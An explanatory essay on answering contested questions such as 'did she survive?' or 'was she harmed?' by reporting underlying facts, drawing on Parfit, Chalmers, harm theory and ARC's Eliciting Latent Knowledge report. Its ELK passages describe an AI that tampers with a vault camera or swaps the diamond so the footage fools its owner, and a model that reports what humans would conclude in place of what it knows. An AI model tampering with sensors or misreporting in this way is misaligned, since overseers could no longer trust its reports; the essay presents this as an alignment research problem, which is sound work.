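# Reporting underlying facts instead of verdicts on contested concepts

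## Why can "did she survive?" stay open when all the facts are known?

Most questions about what happened to a person can be answered, if necessary by finding out more. A few can stay open even then, because they depend on a contested concept, one whose application to some cases people dispute even though they agree on the facts. Survival and harm are both contested concepts. A verdict is a yes-or-no application of a contested concept to a case, such as "she survived". The underlying facts are the more detailed facts on which the verdict depends, stated without the contested word. Philosophers have argued over verdicts of survival at least since the seventeenth century, when John Locke tied a person's identity to memory. The question now matters in practice too, because people build AI systems that predict events and answer questions about them, and they have to decide what such a system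 should reply when it can trace the events in detail but the verdict still does not follow.

### The diamond in the vault

AI safety researchers came to this problem through an easier question, whether a diamond is still in its vault. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of keeping AI systems honest and safe, imagines a building called the SmartVault. It has so many sensors and actuators that its owner needs an AI to operate them. A learned predictor takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would show afterwards. People judge which of these videos look good, another model learns to predict their judgements, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video should please people most. This protects the diamond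 as long as the actions are simple. Once they are too complicated for anyone to follow, the search may find a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or one that tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken it. The video looks perfect, so the owner approves the plan.

The predictor, though, got the video right, and it could hardly have done so without representing the tampering somewhere in its calculations. A world model is an internal picture of how things are, which a person or an AI uses to predict what will happen. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows about the world when people cannot check the answer. In the vault, the owner wants to ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and hear "no" when it is gone. Training an AI to do this is difficult because she can reward correct answers only where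 she can tell which answers are correct, and an AI that had merely learned to say what a person would conclude from the video would do equally well on those. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from much the same description of ELK and proposes training a language model under evaluators of varying quality, in the hope of drawing out what it knows about an ideal evaluator.

An AI's world model may divide the world into different things from those that human concepts pick out, which is called an ontology mismatch. Christiano and colleagues picture the owner's and the predictor's models as networks of variables. The owner's network may have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's may instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. This mismatch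 is easy to handle because a simple rule translates between the networks (go through the points, find the diamond, and see which of the owner's options covers that location). But an AI might forecast the course of a society by principles that never mention what any individual believes or wants, or its workings might contain little that a person would recognise as a concept at all. Christiano and colleagues worry most about this last, messy kind of mismatch. Goals can be affected too. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) pointed out that if an agent's goal refers to things in its model, the goal may no longer be well defined when the agent replaces that model.

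The question about the diamond at least has an answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes ELK mathematically and guarantees an answer by assuming that the developers and the AI agree on the set of variables and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. It leaves open what an honest answer could be about "a variable which does not map to anything in your world model". An AI whose model tracks cells and memory traces, with no variable for persons, may be in that position when asked "did she survive?". Adding a rule that translates its model into human concepts may not settle the question. There is one right rule for the diamond's location, but there may be several for survival, which agree on every case people have met so far and disagree on a new one. The AI could then understand the human concept and still have no answer, because the concept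 itself does not determine one.

### One operation and three kinds of silence

Suppose Ruth has a brain disease, and future surgeons can replace a person's cells with exact copies, minus the disease. They operate, someone wakes up, and Ruth's sister asks, "Did she survive?"

The sister may ask because she is in the waiting room and nobody has told her anything, which is by far the most common reason for asking. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, grants that when people ask whether they are about to die, they mostly do not know what will happen to their bodies, or whether their brains will go on supporting consciousness. The surgeon can answer the sister's question. Sometimes the missing facts lie outside the case. If we saw an unknown animal go through a strange transformation, we might know every detail of the process and still not know whether the same animal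 had come out of it. We would first have to learn whether the transformation was a normal stage in the life of that species or a way of reproducing.

Suppose next that the surgeon says the team replaced half of the cells in Ruth's brain and body, and hands over a complete record of the operation. If they had replaced one per cent, nobody would hesitate to say that she survived. With half replaced, many people would not know what to say, and the record would not help them, because "survive" has no sharp boundary in this range. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) compares the word to "heap". Nobody thinks there is a hidden fact about whether eight grains of sand make a heap, and if we needed an answer, we could rule that ten do and nine do not. Few people would accept such a ruling as easily if it were about whether Ruth survived.

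Suppose finally that the surgeons replaced everything at once. They destroyed Ruth's brain and body and built a duplicate with all her memories and her temper. The amount replaced is no longer borderline, yet her sister says Ruth died on the table and her husband says she survived. The sister wants to know whether the living creature she grew up with is still alive, and the husband wants to know whether he still has the companion who shares his past. Both call this "surviving" because until now the two always went together. Each can appeal to a philosophical theory. On what Parfit calls the Physical Criterion, a person continues to exist only if enough of her brain continues to exist to be the brain of a living person. On the Psychological Criterion, what counts is an overlapping chain of memories, intentions, beliefs and traits of character, so long as the chain has the right kind of cause.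 Much of the disagreement is about what the right kind of cause is. By his own theory, the husband is wrong if it must be the normal cause, a persisting brain, and right if any reliable cause will do.

A question is indeterminate if the facts and the meaning of its words together do not settle the answer. The question asked in the waiting room is not indeterminate, but the one about the half-replaced Ruth looks like a clear example. The case of total replacement is arguable, since a firm believer in the Physical Criterion will say that "survive" has a settled meaning and that the husband has got it wrong. Some philosophers, called epistemicists, hold that even "heap" has an exact border that nobody can find. If they are right, the half-replaced Ruth either survived or did not, and no one will ever know which. For the sister, who has read the whole record and must decide what to tell the family,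 this is little different from having no answer.

### Parfit's empty question

Parfit claims that we could know everything about a person's body and mind and still find no answer to "would it still be me?" *Personal identity* (Parfit, 1971) denies that this question must have a definite answer, and opens with cases in which we know the answer to every other question but have no idea how to answer this one. In *Reasons and Persons*, he calls such a question empty and gives the example of a club that stops meeting. Some years later, a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. Is it the same club? If no rule or law covers the point, and the members themselves would not answer, then "it is the same club" is neither true nor false. Nobody feels that something remains hidden, because a club's existence involves only people meeting under certain rules, and we know all about the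 meetings and the rules. "The same club" and "a new club exactly like it" describe the same events. Parfit holds that persons are like clubs in this way. He thinks a person's existence involves only a body and a connected series of thoughts, experiences and other events, a view he calls Reductionism.

His main argument for it is a series of cases in which scientists replace a body and mind by degrees. At one end they do nothing to him. In the next case they replace a few of his cells with cells modelled on those of Greta Garbo at the age of thirty, so that the person who wakes up has lost a few of Parfit's memories, seems to remember a little of Garbo's life, and enjoys acting. Further along there is less of Parfit and more of Garbo, and at the far end the scientists destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Garbo out of new matter. Who wakes up in the middle? It cannot be Parfit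 in every case, because the last woman has no connection with him of any kind. If the question always has an answer, there must be two neighbouring cases, differing by a few cells and one small psychological change, such that he lives through one and dies in the other. Parfit finds it hard to believe that the difference between life and death could be so slight. Nor could any experiment locate the border, since what the person who wakes up believes about who he or she is proves nothing. What remains is that in the middle cases the question has no answer. (A simpler series, in which every new cell is an exact duplicate, does not force this conclusion, because there one could say that the person survives even total replacement.)

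Parfit admits that the conclusion is hard to believe about oneself. If I learn that the person who wakes up tomorrow will be in agony, it seems that either I will feel it or I will not. He says this natural belief would be true if each of us were an indivisible soul of the kind Descartes described, because the soul would be either present or absent. Parfit thinks this could have been so but that we have no good evidence for it. The dispute is therefore about whether a person is anything more than a body and a series of connected events. If there are souls, a complete account of the cells and memories leaves out the fact the sister wanted, so replacing the verdict with those facts would not answer her question.

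Another objection is to the use of imaginary cases. W. V. Quine, whom Parfit quotes, complained that asking what sameness of person requires in unprecedented circumstances assumes that words have more force than our past needs have given them. Parfit answers that imaginary cases do show us what we believe about ourselves. But if our past needs gave "survive" its meaning, that is itself a reason to expect no verdict on Ruth, because those needs never included her operation. Parfit agrees that questions about identity do have answers in nearly all actual cases, so the difficulty is confined to strange ones.

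### "Harmed"

"Did they harm her?" can stay open too. The answer depends partly on whether Ruth survived total replacement, because if she did, the surgeons cured her, and if she didn't, they killed her. But people can agree about survival and still disagree about harm. In another story in *Reasons and Persons*, a scanner on Earth records the narrator without destroying him, and a replica wakes up on Mars. The scanner has damaged the narrator's heart, so he will die within days, while the replica will live for another forty years. The two men can talk to each other, and Parfit accepts that they are different people. He still thinks the narrator's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, because in his view what matters is that someone will carry on one's memories, intentions and character, whatever the cause. Someone who agrees that they are different people could naturally think the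 narrator faces something almost as bad as ordinary death.

"Harmed" also has a separate problem, which arises even in realistic cases. To harm someone is, roughly, to make her worse off, either than she was before or than she would otherwise have been. Suppose the surgeons replace so little that nobody doubts the patient is Ruth, but she wakes up with ten years of memories gone. Without the operation, she would have died within months. She is worse off than she was the day before and better off than she would have been. Both comparisons are common, and people who have read the same record will choose between them depending on whether they are thinking of what she lost or what the surgeons saved. It is also vague how much forgetting counts as harm. Christiano and colleagues list "alive, healthy, happy" together as things that could become ambiguous about people, and they take the ambiguity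 as a sign that something has already gone wrong.

The same problem can arise for humanity as a whole. Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* asks who "us" refers to in the warning that AI may kill us all, and why it could not include superintelligent AI systems. Someone who includes them might say that "we" survived even if no human being was left alive.

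The proposal is that an AI asked for a verdict in such a case should instead describe the underlying facts: what stayed the same through the change, what caused the outcome, and what anyone involved felt. People would then decide for themselves whether to say that she survived, or that someone harmed her. But there may be too many facts for anyone to take in, or the facts may be too alien for anyone to know how much they should matter. The AI must also choose which facts to report, and its choice could settle the verdict while seeming to leave it to others.

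## What would an AI report in place of "survived" or "harmed"?

An AI that describes the underlying facts has to work out which facts those are. Much of this can be done with a procedure philosophers devised for arguments in which two people seem to disagree about the world but really disagree about a word. William James described a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps pace with him, so that the trunk is always between them. James said that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means passing to the north of the squirrel and then to the east, south and west of it. He does not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time. Once these meanings are separated, there is nothing left to argue about. The philosopher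 David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what some expression means.

### Banning the word

Chalmers detects such disputes with what he calls the method of elimination. The two people stop using the word that may be causing the trouble, along with its synonyms, and try to state at least part of their disagreement without them. If they can, and the new sentence is not itself a dispute over words, they have a real disagreement and a clearer statement of it. If the new sentence looks suspicious too, they give up the suspicious word in it and try again. If they can't state any disagreement, they were probably arguing about the word. People who argue over whether Pluto is a planet tend to get stuck here, because they agree about its size and orbit.

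The new disagreement may have little to do with the original one, so Chalmers adds a check. Roughly, the new sentence is part of the old dispute if agreeing on it, either that it is true or that it is false, would bring the two people to agree about the old sentence.

Suppose that Ruth's surgeons work slowly this time, replacing all of her neurons over a year with electronic ones that take in and send out the same signals. Her husband says that Ruth survived, and her sister says that she did not. Now suppose that they can't use "survive", "die", "alive" or "same person", or call the woman who came home from the clinic "Ruth". They agree that the woman has no biological neurons and that she can describe what went wrong at Ruth's wedding. But the sister says that the woman feels nothing when she describes it, and the husband disagrees.

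They have found a real disagreement, about whether the woman feels anything. To check whether this is what they were arguing about, each has to imagine changing their mind. Suppose the husband would say he had lost his wife if he came to believe that the woman feels nothing, and the sister would take back what she said if she became convinced that the woman feels as much as anyone does. Then they were arguing about consciousness. But the sister may not take it back, because she misses the living creature she grew up with. In that case they could agree about what the woman feels and still be at odds, and they would have to look for another disagreement, perhaps about whether the family ought to mourn. If they find none, the rest of the quarrel was about the word.

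If they also ban "feels", they will turn to "is conscious", "has experiences" or "there is something it is like to be her", which all make the same claim. Once they have banned all such phrases, they can no longer state the disagreement, but that doesn't show they never had one. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion. If a dispute ends this way and isn't merely verbal, he calls it a bedrock dispute. It involves a concept so basic that no simpler words can clarify it. He thinks "conscious" and the moral "ought" express such concepts, and he discusses "exist" as another candidate. "Car" doesn't express one, because if two people agree on everything else about a vehicle but disagree about whether it is a car, they disagree only about the word.

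The AI should stop replacing words with underlying facts when it reaches bedrock. It can report facts about neurons and memories in place of "survived", but it cannot simply report facts about signals and speech in place of "she is in pain". Parfit makes the same division. He imagines a creature very unlike us that wriggles after an injury, and supposes that we know everything about its behaviour and nervous system but still ask whether it is in great pain or feels nothing. He finds it incredible that this could be a question about words, although he thinks that whether he would survive the replacement of half his cells is just such a question. Daniel Dennett rejects the division. He holds that once we have settled what a creature can discriminate, report and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty. Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument against someone who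 thinks that our words form a web with no bottom layer. If that person is right, no stopping point is privileged, and the AI must choose one.

An AI will usually be answering one person rather than settling a dispute between two, but the method still applies, because a single speaker can also try to say what she means without the word. Chalmers's general advice is to stop asking what X is, ask what we want X to do for us, and then see what can do it. An AI could ask the sister what she wants from "survived". Perhaps she wants someone who can forgive her for what she said in 1998, or someone to whom she still owes money. The AI could also define "survived₁" to mean that enough living brain persists and "survived₂" to mean that there is an overlapping chain of memories and traits with any reliable cause, then answer each question separately, which amounts to giving conditional verdicts.

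She may protest that she wants to know whether Ruth *really* survived. If she believes in souls, she has a further disagreement with her brother-in-law, and can state it with the word "soul". If she does not, Chalmers would reply that, once she knows that Ruth survived₂ and did not survive₁, the only remaining question is how people use the word "survive". Sometimes a good deal depends on that question, and he gives laws, contracts and promises as examples. If Ruth had life insurance, somebody has to decide whether what happened at the clinic counts as a death under the policy, and more facts about her neurons won't settle that.

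### A year of new neurons

When the sister asks whether Ruth survived the year, the AI can take most of the headings for its answer from Parfit's account of what survival consists in. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit claims that we could describe any life impersonally, by listing thoughts, feelings, observations and deeds at different times and the relations between them, without claiming that they all belong to one person. Such a description can't say that the woman who came home *remembers* the wedding, because people can remember only their own experiences, so the word would imply that she is the woman who got married. Parfit therefore speaks of quasi-memories. Someone has a quasi-memory of an experience if she seems to remember it, somebody (not necessarily her) did have it, and the experience caused the apparent memory in the right kind of way.

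Quasi-memories, like lasting intentions, beliefs and traits, are direct psychological links between stages of a life. Suikkanen's *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories* explains that Parfit calls two stages strongly connected if the number of such links between them is at least half the number that hold from one day to the next in the life of nearly every actual person. Psychological continuity requires strong connections only between neighbouring stages. Parfit (1973) stresses that connectedness has degrees and that continuity does not. Suppose that someone loses one memory in a thousand every day and, for simplicity, forms no new ones. She is strongly connected from each day to the next, so the chain never breaks, but she has 69 per cent of her original memories after a year and fewer than 3 per cent after ten years. Someone told only that the chain never broke might assume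 that she had kept nearly all of them. The AI should report both the weakest day-to-day connection and the share of the original links that lasted from beginning to end.

An AI might write the following. The figures in this example are invented, and the percentages in brackets give the AI's confidence in each claim. The labels "January patient" and "December patient" mark dates and leave open whether there was one person or two.

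> *Continuity.* Between January and December, surgeons replaced all of the patient's living neurons with electronic ones (99%), about one in 365 each day, so old and new neurons worked side by side until the last day (99%). In January the patient described 2,000 episodes from earlier life, and in December 1,400 of the same episodes (97%). Healthy people who take this test twice, a year apart, repeat about 1,700. The December patient still has 33 of the January patient's 40 plans (90%). Four friends who knew nothing of the operation noticed no change of character (80%). The connections between each day and the next stayed above nine-tenths of the usual number, except on 14 March, when a bleed in the brain cut them to about six-tenths (75%). *Cause.* Without the operation, the disease would have killed the patient by May (90%). The December patient can describe events from before January because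 each electronic neuron copied the connections of the neuron it replaced (95%). Of the 600 episodes missing in December, ordinary forgetting probably accounts for 300, the bleed for 200 and copying errors for 100 (60%). The surgeons destroyed the old neurons, and nobody has used the data to build a second brain (85%). *Experience.* The patient slept through every session and felt no pain during them (95%). For four days after the bleed, the two halves of the brain could not exchange signals, and there may have been two separate streams of experience (40%). The December patient speaks of feeling cold, hungry and fond of people (99%), and probably does feel these things (80%), but that estimate depends on a theory of consciousness that nobody has been able to test on an electronic brain. *Unknown.* The record does not show what, if anything, the patient felt on 14 March, how many memories the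 January patient had and did not mention, or whether the firm that made the neurons kept the data. Nothing in the record bears on whether people have souls or, if they do, what became of this one.

Some of these lines are included only because someone's verdict could depend on them. One example is that old and new neurons worked side by side. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares a surgeon who replaces his brain in a hundred operations, one part at a time, with a surgeon who removes all the parts before putting in the replicas. The resulting brain is the same. Parfit asks whether joining the new parts to the old ones for a while can make the difference between life and death. He thinks it cannot. People who think we can survive gradual replacement but not copying disagree, so they would want the report to include this fact.

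The line about copying matters to readers who care how the memories got there. Someone who thinks survival requires the normal cause, a persisting brain, can conclude from the word "copied" that the person did not survive. Someone who accepts any cause can ignore the line. Someone who accepts any reliable cause must also consider the 100 copying errors and decide whether a process that loses one episode in twenty is reliable enough.

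The claim that nobody has built a second brain is stranger, because it has nothing to do with the woman in the sister's kitchen. One person cannot be identical with two, so the Psychological Criterion has to include a clause against branching. Parfit describes a traveller whose replica wakes up on Mars and counts as him under this criterion. If scientists near Jupiter later make another replica from the same data, the traveller ceases to exist at that moment, though nobody around him on Mars notices anything. Parfit concludes that whether a second copy exists is relatively trivial, and that identity therefore cannot be what matters. Others conclude that no replica was ever the traveller. Either way, an AI that reported only on the patient and the clinic would have left out a fact that can reverse the verdict.

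Parfit imagines that surgeons put each half of his brain into a different body, and two people wake up who both seem to remember his life. He says that if we know this much, we know everything, and that it is an empty question which of them, if either, is Parfit. He still thinks the best description is that neither of them is. An AI might also offer a best answer to an empty question, as long as it presents the answer as a recommendation about wording and not as a further discovery about what happened.

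The four days in March have a basis in real medicine. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have cut the fibres that connect the brain's two hemispheres, and in later tests the patients responded as if each hemisphere had its own field of awareness. One patient complained that his left hand sometimes pushed his wife away when he embraced her. In such a case, the question "what did the patient feel?" may need two answers, and an AI that assumed a single subject would already have the experiential facts wrong.

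### How much detail?

The AI could have given the sister a much shorter answer: "Over a year, surgeons replaced the patient's diseased neurons with electronic ones. The woman who came home can describe most of what the patient described before, behaves much as the patient did, and is probably conscious." She could take that in standing in a corridor, and if she thinks that only living tissue counts, it is all she needs. But it leaves out the bleed, the 300 episodes lost beyond ordinary forgetting, and the question of a second brain, and a reader who would have cared about them can't tell that they are missing.

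At the other extreme, the AI could hand over the log of the operation, which lists every neuron's position, its connections, when it was replaced and the settings of the device that replaced it. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at one line a second the sister would need about 2,700 years to read it. Unlike both of the shorter versions, the log would let her check how the AI counted. To write "1,400 of 2,000 episodes", the AI had to decide what counts as one episode, and the wedding could be one memory or fifty. A different way of counting would give a different share, and someone who suspected the AI of choosing a flattering unit could recount from the log. (Whether any unit can be neutral between the verdicts is a separate difficulty.) But the log doesn't describe memories, plans or pains, so however hard the sister thought about the word "survive", she could not get an answer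 from the log without a complete neuroscience.

Parfit addresses nearly the same point in a reply to Mark Johnston. Parfit had argued that if one fact just consists in others, only those others can matter. Johnston objected that if everything consists in facts about particles, it would follow that nothing matters, because no fact about a particle matters by itself. Parfit answered that he meant a closer relation. Someone who knows that several trees are growing together on a hill, and knows what "copse" means, can work out that there is a copse on the hill. In the same way, someone who knows the facts about bodily and psychological continuity, and understands the concept of a person, can work out whatever there is to work out about survival. Nobody could do this from the positions of the particles, even with a perfect command of English.

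This suggests that the AI should report facts in as much detail as the contested concept requires, but stop while a person who understands the concept could still apply it without learning a new science. For survival, that means reporting facts about memories, plans, brain tissue, causes and copies. This rule doesn't determine exactly how much detail to give. The AI could put the short answer first, say that it has left things out, and keep the log for anyone who wants to check the counting.

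### Two drugs that cure eighty in a hundred

The same procedure works for harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Drug A cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Drug B cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent, for example through an allergic reaction. Here is what happens to a hundred patients if the allergy is equally common among those who would have recovered without treatment and those who would not.

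| | 50 who would have recovered untreated | 50 who would have died untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50 recover | 30 recover, 20 die of the disease |
| Drug B | 40 recover, 10 die of the allergy | 40 recover, 10 die of the allergy |

Eighty patients recover on either drug, so a system that compares only recovery rates will rank the drugs equally. But drug B kills ten people who would have lived without treatment, while drug A kills nobody. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer A.

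Richens and colleagues put this into a formula. Recovery scores 1 and death scores 0. The harm a treatment does to a patient is how much higher she would have scored under some default action, here no treatment, or zero if she would not have scored higher. Averaged over all patients, the harm of drug B is the probability that a patient dies on B and would have recovered without it, which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Benefit is how much higher a patient scores with the treatment than she would have without it, and it averages 0.4 for B and 0.3 for A. Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected score over the default always equals benefit minus harm, which is 0.3 − 0 for drug A and 0.4 − 0.1 for drug B. Both gains are 0.3, so an agent that considers only the total has no reason to prefer either drug. Richens and colleagues let the agent subtract a penalty of λ times the harm. Drug A still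 scores 0.8 because it does no harm, while drug B scores 0.8 − 0.1λ. Any λ above zero favours A, but the formula does not determine how large λ should be, and if B cured a few more people, the choice between the drugs would depend on its size.

An AI could report the table and leave λ to the patients and doctors, but it could not get the table from an ordinary trial. A trial of either drug would find that 50 per cent of patients recover without it and 80 per cent with it. The 20 per cent who die on the drug might all be people who would have recovered without it, or none of them might be, so the trial is compatible with any harm between 0 and 20 per cent for both drugs. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a later paper with almost the same title that argues against measuring harm in this way, applies bounds of this kind to a treatment with strong antibiotics. It adds that a doctor cannot know before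 prescribing them whether a given patient would do better without them. Narrowing the range requires knowing how the drug works and who is allergic to it. The AI's report should therefore say that the figure of ten depends on the assumption that the allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered without the drug and those who would not.

The same applies to individuals. Tom took drug B, had an allergic reaction and died. Of the twenty who die this way, ten would have recovered untreated. Asked whether Tom was harmed, an AI would report that the drug killed him within the hour, that he would have had a 50 per cent chance of recovering without treatment and an 80 per cent chance on drug A, and that nobody had a test that could have detected the allergy. If his family still disagree after that, they disagree about what someone ought to have done or about what "harmed" means.

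### Worse off than what?

The formula compares how a patient fares with how she would otherwise have fared, not with how she was before. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account of harm, and Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defines "otherwise" as the closest possible world where the event does not occur. Richens and colleagues call the account the most widely accepted definition of harm, and it captures the difference between drug A and drug B.

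This account runs into trouble with the other ten people whom drug B kills. The drug stopped their hearts, but the disease would have killed them anyway, so they are no worse off than they would have been without the drug, and by this account it did not harm them. Many people find this hard to believe. Philosophers call it the problem of pre-emption, in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. The problem gets worse if we replace the disease with a second poisoner, because then neither poisoner harmed the victim, since the other would have killed him anyway.

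The counterfactual account also has a problem with omissions. Suppose Tom's neighbour means to give him her old piano, which he would have loved, and then decides to keep it. He is worse off than if she had not changed her mind, so by this account she harmed him, although most of us would say only that she failed to benefit him.

Richens and colleagues think that the account can handle these cases. They note that philosophers of causation have long struggled with the same puzzles about backup causes, and they add a more complicated measure that follows the path by which an action leads to its outcome. They also replace "if the agent had not acted" with a default action that someone has to specify. They suggest that the natural default is a placebo when measuring the effect of a medicine, and standard practice when judging a negligent doctor. The choice of default changes how much harm is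 counted. Compared with no treatment, drug B harms ten patients in a hundred. Compared with drug A, it harms sixteen if the allergy is unrelated to whether A would have worked, because eighty would have recovered on A and a fifth of those are allergic. Drug A harms nobody compared with no treatment, but by the same reasoning it harms sixteen compared with drug B, because they would have recovered on B and die on A.

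Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) that the counterfactual account recognises only "but-for" causes, without which the outcome would not have occurred, and that it has no default value. Their default is a level of well-being that counts as normal in the context, and an outcome can be a harm only if it falls below that level. If not owning the piano is normal for Tom, his neighbour did not harm him by keeping it. With a richer notion of cause, the drug can also be the cause of death for the ten patients who were dying anyway, and whether it harmed them depends on whether being alive was normal for people as ill as they were. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that the answer depends heavily on the default and on how one scores the outcomes, and their definition takes both as given, along with the causal model.

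Other philosophers drop the comparison with what would have happened and say that to harm someone is to cause her to be in a bad state. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* notes that supporters of this causal account disagree about what makes a state bad. Some say it must be bad in itself, some say it is enough that she is worse off than before, and others bring back the comparison by asking whether she would have been better off not being in that state. If death counts as bad, at least one version lets us say that drug B harmed all twenty people it killed. But the paper concludes that neither the counterfactual account nor the causal one is likely to be true, because both face seemingly fatal counterexamples.

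### Should we drop "harm" altogether?

In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Ben Bradley proposed that moral theorists stop using the concept of harm. He lists what a theory of harm should achieve, and Rabenberg's *Harm* (2015) counts seven items. The most obvious is that the theory must fit the data, so it must not find harm where there is none or miss it where it exists. According to de Villiers-Botha's *Harm* (2018), Bradley thinks that the counterfactual account is the most plausible one available and that the problems of omission and pre-emption are fatal to it. If the best theory fails and the others do worse, he sees no point in basing moral principles on the concept.

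Bradley asks moral theorists to always replace "harm" with the underlying facts, which the AI would do only when a verdict is in doubt. His proposal looks less drastic in practice. "Drug B harms ten patients in a hundred" becomes "drug B kills ten patients who would have recovered without treatment, and ten who would not", which is longer but more informative. The doctors can still defend their preference for drug A, and other people can still disagree with them, without using the word "harm". The doctors can say that a death caused by a doctor is worse than a death that a doctor failed to prevent.

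Hanna tries to defend the counterfactual account against both problems, but de Villiers-Botha argues that the defense fails and that both problems arise because the account cannot accommodate our tacit assumptions about well-being when we judge that someone has been harmed. Rabenberg rejects several existing theories and makes what he calls a modest case for a new one. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against Alastair Norcross, who thinks that whether an act counts as harming depends on the context in which we discuss it. The paper also points out that many rules rely on the concept of harm, from the Hippocratic "do no harm" to John Stuart Mill's principle that only preventing harm to others can justify coercing an adult.

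A more general reply draws on Chalmers, who observes that many words have no clear definition. The lack of one for "harm" is therefore unsurprising and a poor reason to drop the word. He also allows that a language may capture an important distinction through long use before anyone can say what it is. If nearly everyone sees the twenty deaths on drug B as different in kind from the twenty on drug A, the word may mark a difference that the list of probabilities leaves out. I think this is a good reason to keep "harm" in ordinary speech, but it doesn't help much when people who know the probabilities apply the word differently.

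The AI also can't always avoid the word "harmed", because other people have already used it. Suppose a hospital has promised its patients an inquiry into any drug that harms more than fifteen in a hundred. Drug B harms ten, sixteen or twenty in a hundred, depending on whether we compare it with no treatment, compare it with drug A, or count everyone it killed. The AI can give all three figures and explain where each comes from, but the hospital still has to decide what "harms" means in its promise.

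## What did the Alignment Research Center want an AI to report in unclear cases?

In the appendices to their report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano and colleagues aim for narrow elicitation, which means asking an AI only questions that people already understand and could answer clearly if they knew what had happened. This is much less than a full account of the facts. The AI doesn't have to rule on unclear cases or explain concepts that people lack, and important things may happen that nobody knows how to ask about. But it must be able to say whether things look normal for the normal reason.

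Suppose a camera shows a family having breakfast. Any viewer would assume the simple explanation, that the people are alive and eating and a working camera is filming them. Christiano and colleagues list other ways to get the same picture. The data might not come from the camera, or the camera might be pointing at a film of the family or at automata built to look like them. The people might be actors trained to seem happy, or the original family with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In all these cases, somebody had to do extra work. A film can show anything, for example, so someone must have taken trouble to make it show this family's usual morning.

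The AI has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from the alternatives, but it doesn't have to say which alternative is true or how anyone carried it out. If kidnappers took the father in the night and left a double, the AI could say that the two men look alike by chance. Christiano and colleagues would accept that answer because the listener would still learn that this isn't simply the man who was there yesterday.

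### A chair, a strawberry and a bad smell

Christiano and colleagues think that research on ELK should mostly ignore borderline cases, because the methods proposed so far fail in cases nobody would dispute. They still work through a few borderline cases to show what they want an AI to report.

An AI's world model might contain only physical fields that change from moment to moment, and no lasting objects. If someone gets up from a chair at 7:05, comes back at 7:06 and asks whether this is the same chair, the AI should ordinarily say yes, because "the same chair" is how people explain why the chair still looks as it did. If somebody has switched it for a matching one, it is plainly false to say that it has been standing there the whole time, and equally false if somebody replaced it one tiny piece at a time during that minute. People could disagree about whether the result of the gradual replacement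 is the same chair, and the AI can stay out of that argument, but it can't say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it.

In the old puzzle of the ship of Theseus, the owners replace a ship's planks one by one until none of the original wood is left. The ship looks the same because people tend to choose new planks that resemble the old ones. Christiano and colleagues care much less about whether it is the same ship than about whether the AI can distinguish this explanation from one in which nobody touched the ship, or one in which it looks the same "for reasons beyond your ken".

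Suppose people ask an AI to make a strawberry from scratch and put it on a plate. It isn't clear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so the AI doesn't have to say whether this is one. But if they ask how the object got there, it does have to answer. If it used methods that no human could follow, it can say that the atoms came together at random, or that something happened that they can't understand. Either way, they learn that nobody picked it from a strawberry plant. If somebody did pick it, they can ask where the plant came from, then where its seed came from, and so on back to a plant that was growing before the AI did anything strange.

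How much the AI must say depends on what people thought they understood. Alice asks Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. Unknown to her, tiny machines in his brain influenced the electrical field in a neuron and made him say it. The AI may call this randomness, since Alice expected no better explanation. Then she asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". This time she thinks she can explain his answer: he knows it and is being honest. If someone has hollowed out that part of his brain, and a machine computes the answer and makes him say it, the AI would be wrong to say that he learned it at school.

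In the last example, the AI knows that viruses cause flu, but the people overseeing it blame miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party. Christiano and colleagues think the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real does make people at the same party fall ill together, and "miasma" is the overseers' word for it. If a terrorist had poisoned everyone on the guest list, the AI should not call it miasma, though the pattern would look the same. They admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, and that they would never accept a case about miasma as proof that a method fails. But people who are told that miasma was present will open the windows and keep shaking hands. Narrow elicitation doesn't require the AI to tell them that those who fell ill had been close to a man with a cough, though they could understand this without a theory of germs.

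The Alignment Research Center also would not require the AI to report the page of facts about the year of new neurons. If Ruth's sister asked why the woman in her kitchen can describe the wedding, the AI could not answer only "because she was there and remembers it", but "for reasons you can't understand" would be acceptable.

### How clear is a clear question?

Readers questioned the line between clear and unclear cases as soon as ARC announced the report on the forum LessWrong. In the vault example, the problem is that a bad outcome looks good on camera. One reader pointed out a second problem, that the world may become so strange that people would not know what to call an outcome even if they saw everything. Ajeya Cotra replied that ARC was setting this strangeness aside, but that an incomprehensible event still counts if it has an effect people can understand. For example, a thief's technology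 may be beyond human comprehension, but people can understand that the diamond is missing.

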